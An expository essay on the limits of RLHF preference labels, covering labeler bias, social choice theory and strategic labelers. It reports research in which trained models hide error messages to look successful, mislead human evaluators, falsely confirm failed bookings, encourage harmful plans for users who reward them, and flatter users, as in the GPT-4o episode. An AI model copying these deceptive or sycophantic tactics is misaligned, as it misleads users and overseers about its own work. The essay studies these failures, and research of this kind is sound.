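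Correcting a bias that labelers share requires changing what they know or what they judge. Crowdworkers in the *Safe RLHF* project agreed 69.0 percent of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.5 percent on which was safer, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference. Part of the disagreement over the overall preference therefore came from the question they were asked. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can draw everyone's attention to a missed error, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague.

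Some disagreement survives even careful procedures. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a set of reward models on data that people and language models curated together, and still reports uncertainty over tone and over how informative or cautious an answer should be. Some of this uncertainty may reflect real differences in what people want, which no correction should remove. The policy can also create new errors by learning what persuades labelers, so a bias that developers have measured once may change in size.

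When a mistake can be detected, time is often better spent on making one careful judgement than on collecting more labels. Fifteen labels at three minutes each take 45 minutes, and if most labelers miss the error, the majority will be right about a fifth of the time. In the same 45 minutes, one person could open the links and look up the number of electors.

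## What happens when the policy learns to sway the people who label?

Labelers may make more mistakes as training goes on, because the policy writes the text they judge and training rewards whatever wins their approval. This would make the mistakes they share harder to manage than if those mistakes stayed the same.

Chess also allows deception. A player can offer a pawn that looks free and then checkmate the opponent who takes it. The trap fools the opponent, but the opponent doesn't decide the result. Checkmate wins the game however the player achieved it. AlphaZero can make only legal moves, and none of them changes what counts as checkmate.

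In RLHF, the labeler who reads a response also judges it, mostly from evidence in the response itself. A policy can therefore gain approval by improving its answers or by making equally good answers look better, and the label is the same in both cases. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If some wrong answers sound convincing and labelers approve them, training makes similar answers more common.

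Fresh labels can expose a response that exploits a weakness only the reward model has, like the string of "the the the" in Karpathy's example. But the reward model may also have learned weaknesses from the labelers. A response that exploits one of these fools the labelers too, so fresh labels confirm its high score. Collecting labels in rounds repaired much of the damage in the gold-model experiments, but it cannot reliably correct weaknesses that the labelers share.

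### Labelers who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns when labelers cannot see everything the policy did. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software by running commands, and the labeler sees only the log of messages the commands print. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log, so an installation may have failed even if the log shows no errors.

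The theory assumes that the labeler judges what is visible, o, by its expected value:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

Here s is a possible course of events, G(s) is its true value, and B(s | o) is the probability that the labeler gives it after seeing o. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with V in place of the score. Lang and colleagues show that, if events fully determine what the labeler sees, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns V instead of G. The best policy under V is the one whose work looks best. They prove that when this policy is not optimal under G, it must show "deceptive inflation" (its work looks better than it is), "overjustification" (it gives up some true value to make a good impression), or both.

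Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one is worth 0, and the labeler believes that an empty log means success 80 percent of the time. The labeler then values an empty log at 4.8. A failure is rated 0 if the log shows the error and 4.8 if the assistant hides it, so training favors hiding it. Now suppose the assistant can print a long report that proves the installation worked but wastes enough of the user's time to reduce the installation's value to 5. The labeler rates this outcome at 5 but rates a success with an empty log at only 4.8, even though it is worth 6. Training therefore favors printing the report as well.

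More labels would not help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited number. A labeler who knew exactly how the policy behaved could work out how often an empty log hides a failure, but Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. Training also makes such knowledge harder to get, because the 80 percent estimate may have been accurate for a starting policy that never hid errors but becomes wrong once the policy hides all of them.

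Developers could try to correct for the labeler's belief. If they know that the labeler trusts an empty log 80 percent of the time, they can divide the apparent gap of 4.8 by 0.8 to recover the true gap of 6, provided that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one. But an empty log might also conceal a security hole that no log ever shows, and the labels would provide only one equation for two unknown values. Lang and colleagues prove that knowing the labeler's beliefs sometimes determines the true values, up to a constant, and sometimes leaves an ambiguity that no number of comparisons can remove. Their small experiments suggest that the correction can help, but in practice developers would have to estimate those beliefs.

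Showing labelers the full record is a more direct remedy, because they can then see how bad a failure is. This keeps working as the policy improves if the policy cannot alter the record and labelers have time to read it, but real logs may run to thousands of lines.

### A test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter policy read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy of the same size wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. The researchers could check whether the answers and programs were correct, because several people working without a time limit had established the right answers about the passages, and the programming problems came with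 an average of 34 unit tests each.

The researchers trained the question-answering policy against either a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's evaluations of answers and arguments, or a general one, fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. They had too few human evaluations of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest unit tests, which imitated how their evaluators checked programs. The results of this rule correlated with the evaluators' judgments at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

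The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question answering and gave them three minutes per question. They also hired 10 students who knew Python and gave them ten minutes per program, during which they could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each experiment, without knowing whether an output came from the policy before or after reinforcement learning, and earned more for correct verdicts. In the table, the false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

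| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluation error, before → after | False approval, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved the policies' outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

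At these rates, asking more people would have become harmful after training with the task-specific reward. If every wrong answer had the same chance of approval and evaluators erred independently, a majority of five would have approved 33 percent of the wrong answers before that training and 77 percent afterwards.

Lack of effort does not explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds) than on those from the original (540 seconds). After training, wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests evaluators wrote. One passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests.

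Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. These policies did become more correct, and false approval rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. In the programming task, the evaluators' confidence also matched the truth more closely.

### Problems in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. They estimate that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Neither reward model saw the passage. Because the policy could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded. When they reran the experiment, the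 trained policies chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

They then fixed the version with the general reward by using a newer Llama model, giving the policy and the reward model the full passages, and letting the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose.

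Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or repair the other two versions. In the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional and meant to reflect realistic human evaluation, but the original paper does not mention it.

The evaluators' mistakes were still real, so the experiment shows that people can become worse at judging a policy when its training rewards plausible arguments and gives it little chance to be right. But the experiment is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because correct answers were a good way to earn reward in the repaired version. The same conditions could still arise without a programming error on questions too hard for both the policy and the people whose labels trained the reward model.

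### More time, tools and written critiques

The evaluators could not have read the passages in the time they had. At 250 words a minute, 5,000 tokens take about 15 minutes to read, five times the limit. More time would have exposed many of the errors, since people without a time limit had produced the correct answers. But it would make each label at least five times as expensive, and the time required grows as policies produce longer and more complex work.

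Tools can show labelers things they would miss by reading alone. The programming evaluators could run the code, but their error rate still rose by 14 points because the reward had favored programs that passed simple tests. The benchmark's full set of tests was much harder for a wrong program to pass. A tool stays useful if it reveals facts that the policy cannot change, such as whether a payment arrived. If it runs the same few checks every time, training can produce work that passes those checks but fails elsewhere.

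A language model can also write a critique that points out possible errors. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built CriticGPT, which does this for code. Checking a suspected bug on line 40 is usually easier than searching a whole program for one, so a critique can make labeling faster and more accurate. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisted evaluation had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though they name a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues as an exception.

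How long critiques keep helping labelers probably depends on whether the critic improves along with the policy. If the critic is fixed, training would favor errors that it misses. A critic that keeps training could learn to find those errors, but if it is rewarded when the labeler agrees with it, it may also learn to report convincing faults that do not exist. Debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge, is one attempt to make this kind of competition useful.

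### Flattery in preference labels

A response can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy when the agreement is undeserved. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in the helpfulness labels that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the labelers' choices from these features with 71.3 percent accuracy, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

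No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. Labelers also favored truthful responses, other things being equal.

The researchers also tested whether reward models and people would rate unusually persuasive flattery above the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, instructed a model to agree with each one, and used a reward model to select the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained partly on human labels, scored these responses above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the flattering response, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering response still won 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also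 tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else, so the flattery was not aimed at them.

As Claude 2 was trained on such preferences with reinforcement learning, it gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But selecting the best of up to 32 responses with the same reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and imitation probably also contribute.

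Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model assess the user's claim before scoring how much each response agreed with it. On a test set, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of the majority of human judges 92 percent of the time.

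In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The more agreeable response often won when the user's claim was valid. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

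These results weaken the explanation that models flatter users because labelers generally like flattery. Even so, optimization can magnify a small preference. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59 percent of the comparisons in Anthropic's data. If agreement alone explained this preference, a reward model fitted to it would score the agreeable response about 0.35 points higher. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy would then give that response around 35 times the odds it would have had with equal scores.

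A reward model could learn to reward agreement only when a claim is valid, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims may teach it to reward agreement in general, even if every label is correct. They suggest balancing the data with enough claims that need correction. This would help when labelers recognize a good correction, but not when flattery has fooled them.

### Feedback from users

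A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, but it may have a lot about the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a policy can learn from users' reactions by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

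In one setting, the policy tried to book a trip with a tool that failed without the user seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, users rewarded the policy for encouraging harmful plans, and it learned to do so. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had already been safety-trained.

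The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The policy learned to give it to those users and behaved properly with the others. A policy that can tell users apart can gain from a behavior that most of them penalize. Suppose that harmful encouragement gains one point with 2 percent of users and loses one point with the rest. Averaged over all users, offering it to everyone loses 0.96 points, while offering it only to the 2 percent gains 0.02 points.

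Two repairs had limited success. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75 percent of the training examples, but it improved the policy's scores on public safety tests. In the other repair, a second language model removed conversations it considered harmful from the training data. This stopped the false booking claims, but the policy instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

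The researchers simulated all the users with language models and chose settings in which harmful responses would earn good ratings. The results therefore show what training on such ratings can produce, not how common the problem is. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit, because the policy cannot adapt to each of them. They make an exception for annotators who chat with the policy themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

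OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

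OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the account gives no results for a version trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

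Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. In Nie and colleagues' project at Meta, a live test had exposed a bad version because people used it less. OpenAI's live test measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users liked the responses, so it was poorly suited to revealing that they liked them for the wrong reasons.

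### Judging after the outcome is known

A traveler who gives a thumbs up to a false booking confirmation would take it back at the airport. *RLHS* (2025) proposes using simulated hindsight to reduce misalignment in RLHF. Hindsight can expose errors that nobody could see when the response arrived. It should also keep helping as the policy becomes more persuasive, because the traveler still has no booking, however convincing the confirmation is.

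But even a later judgement may come before the harm appears. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later rated the advice based on their experience. The first experience was pleasant, so the ratings rewarded the policy for encouraging them to try it. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but real harms from smoking also take years to appear. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that does not settle how long it would have to wait. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

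Hindsight also depends on who reports the outcome. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that their investments are growing. If the owner relies on those assurances, waiting another year won't reveal the loss, but a bank statement that the system cannot alter would. A letter of condolence has no equivalent record, because the outcome that matters is how the recipient feels about it.

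## Is there a true preference for the labels to measure?

When two labelers disagree about which of two letters of condolence is better, it is unclear whether either of them has made a mistake.

One might doubt that there is a true preference for three separate reasons. A person may have no settled preference until someone asks, people with settled preferences may disagree, and what people prefer may be false or bad for them. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, every labeler may firmly prefer the same comforting answer about a medical symptom, and that answer may still be wrong.

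### Preferences that form when someone asks

If people had fixed preferences, different ways of asking about them should give the same answer. Psychologists call this principle procedure invariance. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested it with 173 students and pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, a safe bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while a long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

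The students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. Indifference doesn't explain the result either, because students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted them. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning.

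Lichtenstein and Slovic questioned one student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When they asked him whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah." If he were willing to trade at his last prices, someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points.

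Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of attempts to explain such reversals or make them disappear. At a Las Vegas casino, 87 percent of the gamblers who chose the safe bet in a typical pair priced the long shot higher. The economists Grether and Plott designed experiments with stronger incentives and many controls to discredit the finding, but still found the reversals. In a later study, only 10 percent of the reversals involved preferences that ran in a circle, while the other 90 percent arose because choosing and pricing gave different answers.

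The effect also appears outside gambling. People tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer, but to put a higher price on the computer. Slovic's explanation is that people need reasons for a choice, and the reasons for cleaner air are nobler. Asked to choose between two road safety programs, 67 percent of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programs equally attractive, and only 4 percent of their answers implied the same choice.

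Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for one. He applies this view mainly to options that are important, complex or unfamiliar. Someone who has read thousands of emails may well already prefer short ones, but is less likely to have an existing preference between two long answers about whether to leave a job.

None of these experiments used chatbot responses, so applying their results to RLHF is an inference. Labeling methods also vary, though, with some projects asking people to choose between two responses and others asking them to rate each one. Suppose 70 percent of people choose response A over response B, but 60 percent give B the higher rating when they score the two separately. Collecting more labels would make both percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which one is the true preference. Chess doesn't have this problem, because replaying the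 moves and inspecting the final position give the same winner.

Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have had stable preferences all along and learned to express them, or they may have formed consistent ones in response to the penalties. Labelers face much less pressure to be consistent. A labeler who contradicts herself loses no money and usually never learns how her labels affected the trained policy.

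### Three consistent labelers and no best response

Suppose instead that every labeler has a complete and stable ranking. Three of them rank responses A, B and C as follows:

- Labeler 1: A over B over C
- Labeler 2: B over C over A
- Labeler 3: C over A over B

Labelers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, labelers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and labelers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a loop, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Whichever response the policy gives, two of the three labelers would have preferred the same alternative.

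A reward model cannot represent this circle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins two thirds of its comparisons with another must score log 2, or about 0.69, higher. A would have to score 0.69 higher than B, B 0.69 higher than C, and C 0.69 higher than A. But the three differences always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the model predicts that each wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. A actually wins two thirds of its comparisons with B and one third of those with C, so the predicted total for A is correct, and the same is true of B and C. Because the totals match, no change to the scores can reduce the loss. The model therefore predicts a tie in every pair, although no pair is tied, and it would predict the same if all three labelers had tossed coins.

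When A, B and C have equal scores, the KL penalty keeps the policy's relative probabilities for them where they started. In practice, a few extra labels may give one response a slight lead. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out that noise in the data breaks such ties, and that a tiny difference in reward can lead to an entirely different policy.

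### The voting rule inside the reward model

Even without a tie, fitting a reward model to people who disagree amounts to holding a vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited labels and a model that can give any response any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The result is much older than RLHF, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for this setting.

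The Borda rule is one of several reasonable choices. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The first three rows below come from the paper, and the last follows from the same votes.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
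|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second | C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A |
| Instant runoff | drop the option with the fewest first places, then recount | A wins, 12 to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | drop the narrowest majority in the cycle | B wins |
| Copeland | count majority victories over other options | three-way tie |

The voters' preferences are the same in every row. Even with a perfect record of them, a developer could not determine which response should win, because that also depends on the rule. Some RLHF projects replace the individual labels on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this switches the rule from Borda to Copeland. An engineer may do this to reduce noise without realizing that it can change the winner.

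The Borda result also depends on which other responses are in the comparison. Suppose the policy writes B twice in slightly different words, and the voters are evenly split between the two versions. C wins 10 more pairwise votes against the new version, for a total of 35. B gains 11.5, with ties counting half, for a total of 35.5. B now beats C, although nobody has changed their opinion of either. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so in RLHF the mix of responses the policy generates can change which one wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but developers must first decide how to measure similarity.

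### Arrow's theorem

Could a better voting rule avoid all these problems? In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and transitive group ranking: it compares every pair, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
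- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how individuals rank A against B. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group ranking.

Groups can still sometimes rank options sensibly under the theorem. Majority rule satisfies its conditions when there are only two options, and many real groups have no cycles in their majority preferences even with more. The theorem also doesn't account for labelers' mistakes, since it takes every ranking as given.

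In RLHF, a reward model that orders at least three responses for any possible group of labelers must therefore give up one of the conditions. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit gives up independence, as when the second copy of B changed the order of B and C without changing anyone's view of them. Conitzer and colleagues consider independence the usual condition to give up, because any rule that keeps it gives one person, or a small group, the power to decide or veto.

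Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so measuring how strongly people prefer each response might avoid it. The randomness in people's choices contains some information about strength. If a labeler chooses A in 99 of 100 comparisons with B, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a large gap in value. But ordinary RLHF pools the labels of many people, and the pooled percentages don't show which people felt strongly.

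Suppose 70 percent of labelers value A one point above B, while 30 percent value B four points above A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018, or about 52 percent of the comparisons. But B's average value across all labelers is half a point higher. A second group, in which everyone values A just 0.07 points above B, would also choose A about 52 percent of the time. The labels from the two groups look the same, even though B has the higher average value in the first group and A has it in the second.

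Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that two comparisons from each labeler can be enough to distinguish such groups, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, because answers from the same person show which preferences go together. Even then, comparing one person's four points with another's one point assumes that both use the same scale.

### When the model overrules everyone

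Real reward models also cannot set each response's score independently, because they have to generalize from features that responses share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) studies models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that Bradley–Terry fitting can then rank response A below response B even though every labeler prefers A.

In an example based on their proof, responses have two features, detail and clarity. Response A has 2 units of detail and 1 of clarity, B has 1 of each, and C has none of either. Two thirds of labelers rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the rest rank them C, B, A. The Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and clarity a weight of zero, because those weights best match the large disagreement between the groups.

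We can now add a near-copy of each response with 0.01 units less detail and 0.01 more clarity. Every labeler may prefer the clearer copies, some because they value clarity and others because they dislike detail. The fitted weights barely change, since such small differences have little effect on the loss. The model still gives detail far more weight than clarity, so it scores each copy slightly below its original, even if every labeler prefers the copy.

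This proves that the failure can happen, not that it is common, and the features of a real reward model usually change during training. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority's ranking when a model of this kind can represent it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates both conditions less often than the ordinary method on real and synthetic preferences, and also tests it on preferences that contain cycles. Such work can make a reward model more faithful to its labelers, but it cannot create a group preference when the labelers have none.

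### Letting responses compete

Swamy and colleagues avoid the single score altogether. Their method looks for a minimax winner, a policy that does as well as possible against whichever rival people would most prefer to it. If P(A, B) is the share of people who prefer A to B, they define the margin

M(A, B) = 2P(A, B) − 1

so that a tie gives 0 and a unanimous preference for A gives 1. The minimax winner may be a mixture of responses, and its average margin against any rival is never below zero.

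In the three-labeler cycle, the minimax winner gives each of A, B and C a third of the time. Against A, it ties when it answers A, loses by a margin of ⅓ when it answers B and wins by ⅓ when it answers C, for an average of zero. The same holds against B and C. A policy that always answered A would lose to C by ⅓.

Among Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, the minimax winner gives B 64 percent of the time, A 27 percent and C 9 percent. C appears least often, though it wins under the Borda rule, which an ordinary reward model approximates. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the minimax winner always gives that response. A minimax winner always exists, even when no such response does.

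To find this mixture, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a judge compares each pair. Each response's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Swamy and colleagues prove that training one policy against its own responses is enough, so a second policy is unnecessary. In experiments with simulated robots, their method found the mixture when different groups' preferences formed a cycle, while a method based on a reward model settled on a single behavior.

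They call this self-play, but the winner is chosen by a person or a model trained to imitate one, not by the rules of a game. If most judges prefer flattery, the flattering response wins, and a policy that competes against itself will learn to flatter. The method represents disagreement better than a single score does, but it doesn't make the judgements more accurate.

The minimax winner has a theoretical advantage when labelers' preferences differ in strength. Halpern and colleagues report results for a setting in which each labeler values responses between 0 and 1 and chooses between them by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number η. Choices follow values more closely when η is higher. At η = 10, a labeler who values A 0.2 points above B chooses A 88 percent of the time. A policy's loss is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided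 by the average value it achieves. For large η, the worst-case loss is at least about η for a policy that always gives the response with the highest Bradley–Terry score, and at most about η/2 for the minimax winner. No method that sees one comparison per labeler can guarantee a smaller loss than the minimax winner does.

Mixing suits some prompts better than others. Someone who asks for a poem may enjoy a different style each time, but someone who asks whether to report a colleague's misconduct may be disturbed if divided opinion leads to opposite advice on different days.

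### Labelers who want to change the result

The discussion so far has assumed that every labeler answers honestly. A labeler who cares about the final policy may do better by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues imagine someone who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5. A rating of 0 makes it 4, which is closer to what this person wants. Using the median instead would remove the incentive to exaggerate in this example, since it is 6 in both cases.

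*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that learn a separate reward function for each labeler and then combine them. With one such method, a single dishonest labeler can make the policy almost as bad as possible for the group, however many labels the others provide. They do this by pretending to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about, which gives them too much influence over the whole policy.

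A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible average value, or 2.5 percent for 40 labelers. They use a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either let one person decide or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule can do badly because one person's favorite may be terrible for the other 39, and the second because both options may be worthless.

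Their partial remedy takes the median of the labelers' fitted weights for each feature. Suppose three labelers weight formality at −1, 0.5 and 1. If the first pretends to have a weight of −100, the average falls to about −33 but the median remains 0.5. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each labeler provides more comparisons. This guarantee assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently, which may not hold for text because adding detail usually adds words.

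These are worst-case results for methods that treat each labeler separately. A contractor paid by the hour may not care which opinions the policy is trained to express, and one person's labels have little influence in a large pooled dataset. The incentive to misreport preferences would be stronger for a political group or a company whose products the policy might recommend. Chess doesn't have this problem because the loser cannot change the result by misreporting it.

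### When a settled preference is wrong

Labelers can all agree, sincerely and consistently, and still be wrong about a fact, such as the total number of presidential electors. A smoker may prefer an answer that plays down the risks of smoking and be worse off for believing it.

In social choice theory, Ge and colleagues contrast people who make noisy estimates of a common truth with people who disagree because they have different values. When values differ, a minority's answers aren't errors, so a method that averages them away discards that minority's view.

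A single response can raise both issues. In an answer about whether to take a new drug, the rate of side effects is a matter of fact, while how much risk is worth accepting depends partly on the patient. A preference label combines the labeler's judgements on both, and an ordinary reward model cannot separate them.

Developers might try to correct labels to reflect what people would want if they were better informed. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind such a correction correspond to anything real. They also warn that someone could abuse the power to correct labels by removing inconvenient feedback. The risk of abuse is smaller when the correction concerns a fact, such as the number of electors, because others can check it. Correcting a fact also requires no theory of what the labeler truly values.

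### Why not declare the label the outcome?

The rules of Go are a human invention too. Black moves first, so White receives extra points as compensation, and Go associations have changed the number over the years. A game that White wins by half a point today would have been a loss for White under some older rules. There is still no doubt about who won, because the rules in use for a game define its winner. We could similarly stipulate that the response a labeler prefers has won. Labels would then contain no noise or bias, because they would define the winner instead of measuring something.

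Cycles are no obstacle to this proposal, since every round of rock-paper-scissors has a clear result even though the three moves form a cycle. Nor are constructed preferences, since the stipulation could fix the procedure as one labeler, two responses, three minutes and a forced choice. A labeler who would have answered differently on another day is then no more of a problem than a Go player who would have moved differently.

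RLHF developers collected preference labels as evidence of something beyond the preference itself, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a user will find it helpful. A labeler who learns that the answer she preferred contains made-up references will usually say that she chose wrongly. The rules of Go define winning as having more points, so a player who loses by half a point may call the rules unfair, but he cannot say that he won under them.

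Developers treat labels as evidence too. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to reward honest answers, which would make no sense if any answer they rewarded counted as right. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update even though users who tried it before release had seemed to like it. If their approval had worked like a game outcome, the update would have counted as a success.

If we defined winning as pleasing the labeler, manipulation would also be a legitimate way to win, and a policy that gained approval with a false booking confirmation would have played well. A program might become superhuman at this game, but few people would want to use it to plan a trip.

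For some tasks, the label can measure almost exactly what the task is meant to achieve. If a comedian wants a joke that makes this audience laugh, the audience's laughter shows whether the joke worked. But RLHF normally uses labelers to predict what other people will find funny, so their labels are evidence about how a later audience will react. Most responses also never get a label, so the reward model could score them wrongly even if labels were right by definition.

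### The case for a fair procedure

A defender of the stipulation has a good argument even without the claim that labels are like Go results. Societies often settle questions by procedure when no one can measure the right answer. An election gives someone an office without proving that she was the best candidate. Perhaps developers should stop looking for a true preference and build a procedure that people have reason to accept. Slovic quotes a similar proposal that people who design surveys to put a price on environmental damage should work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects".

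One such procedure is a written standard. A company can require answers to cite a source for every statistic and to put the conclusion first, so labelers don't have to invent their own criteria. Their labels are then evidence of whether a response meets the standard, and someone else can check them. But a standard that requires both honesty and kindness still leaves labelers to decide how a response should tell a novelist that her book is dull. Someone also has to choose the standard, and it can require the wrong things even if it is followed perfectly. Halpern and colleagues note that combining people's views on principles raises the same problems as combining their views on responses.

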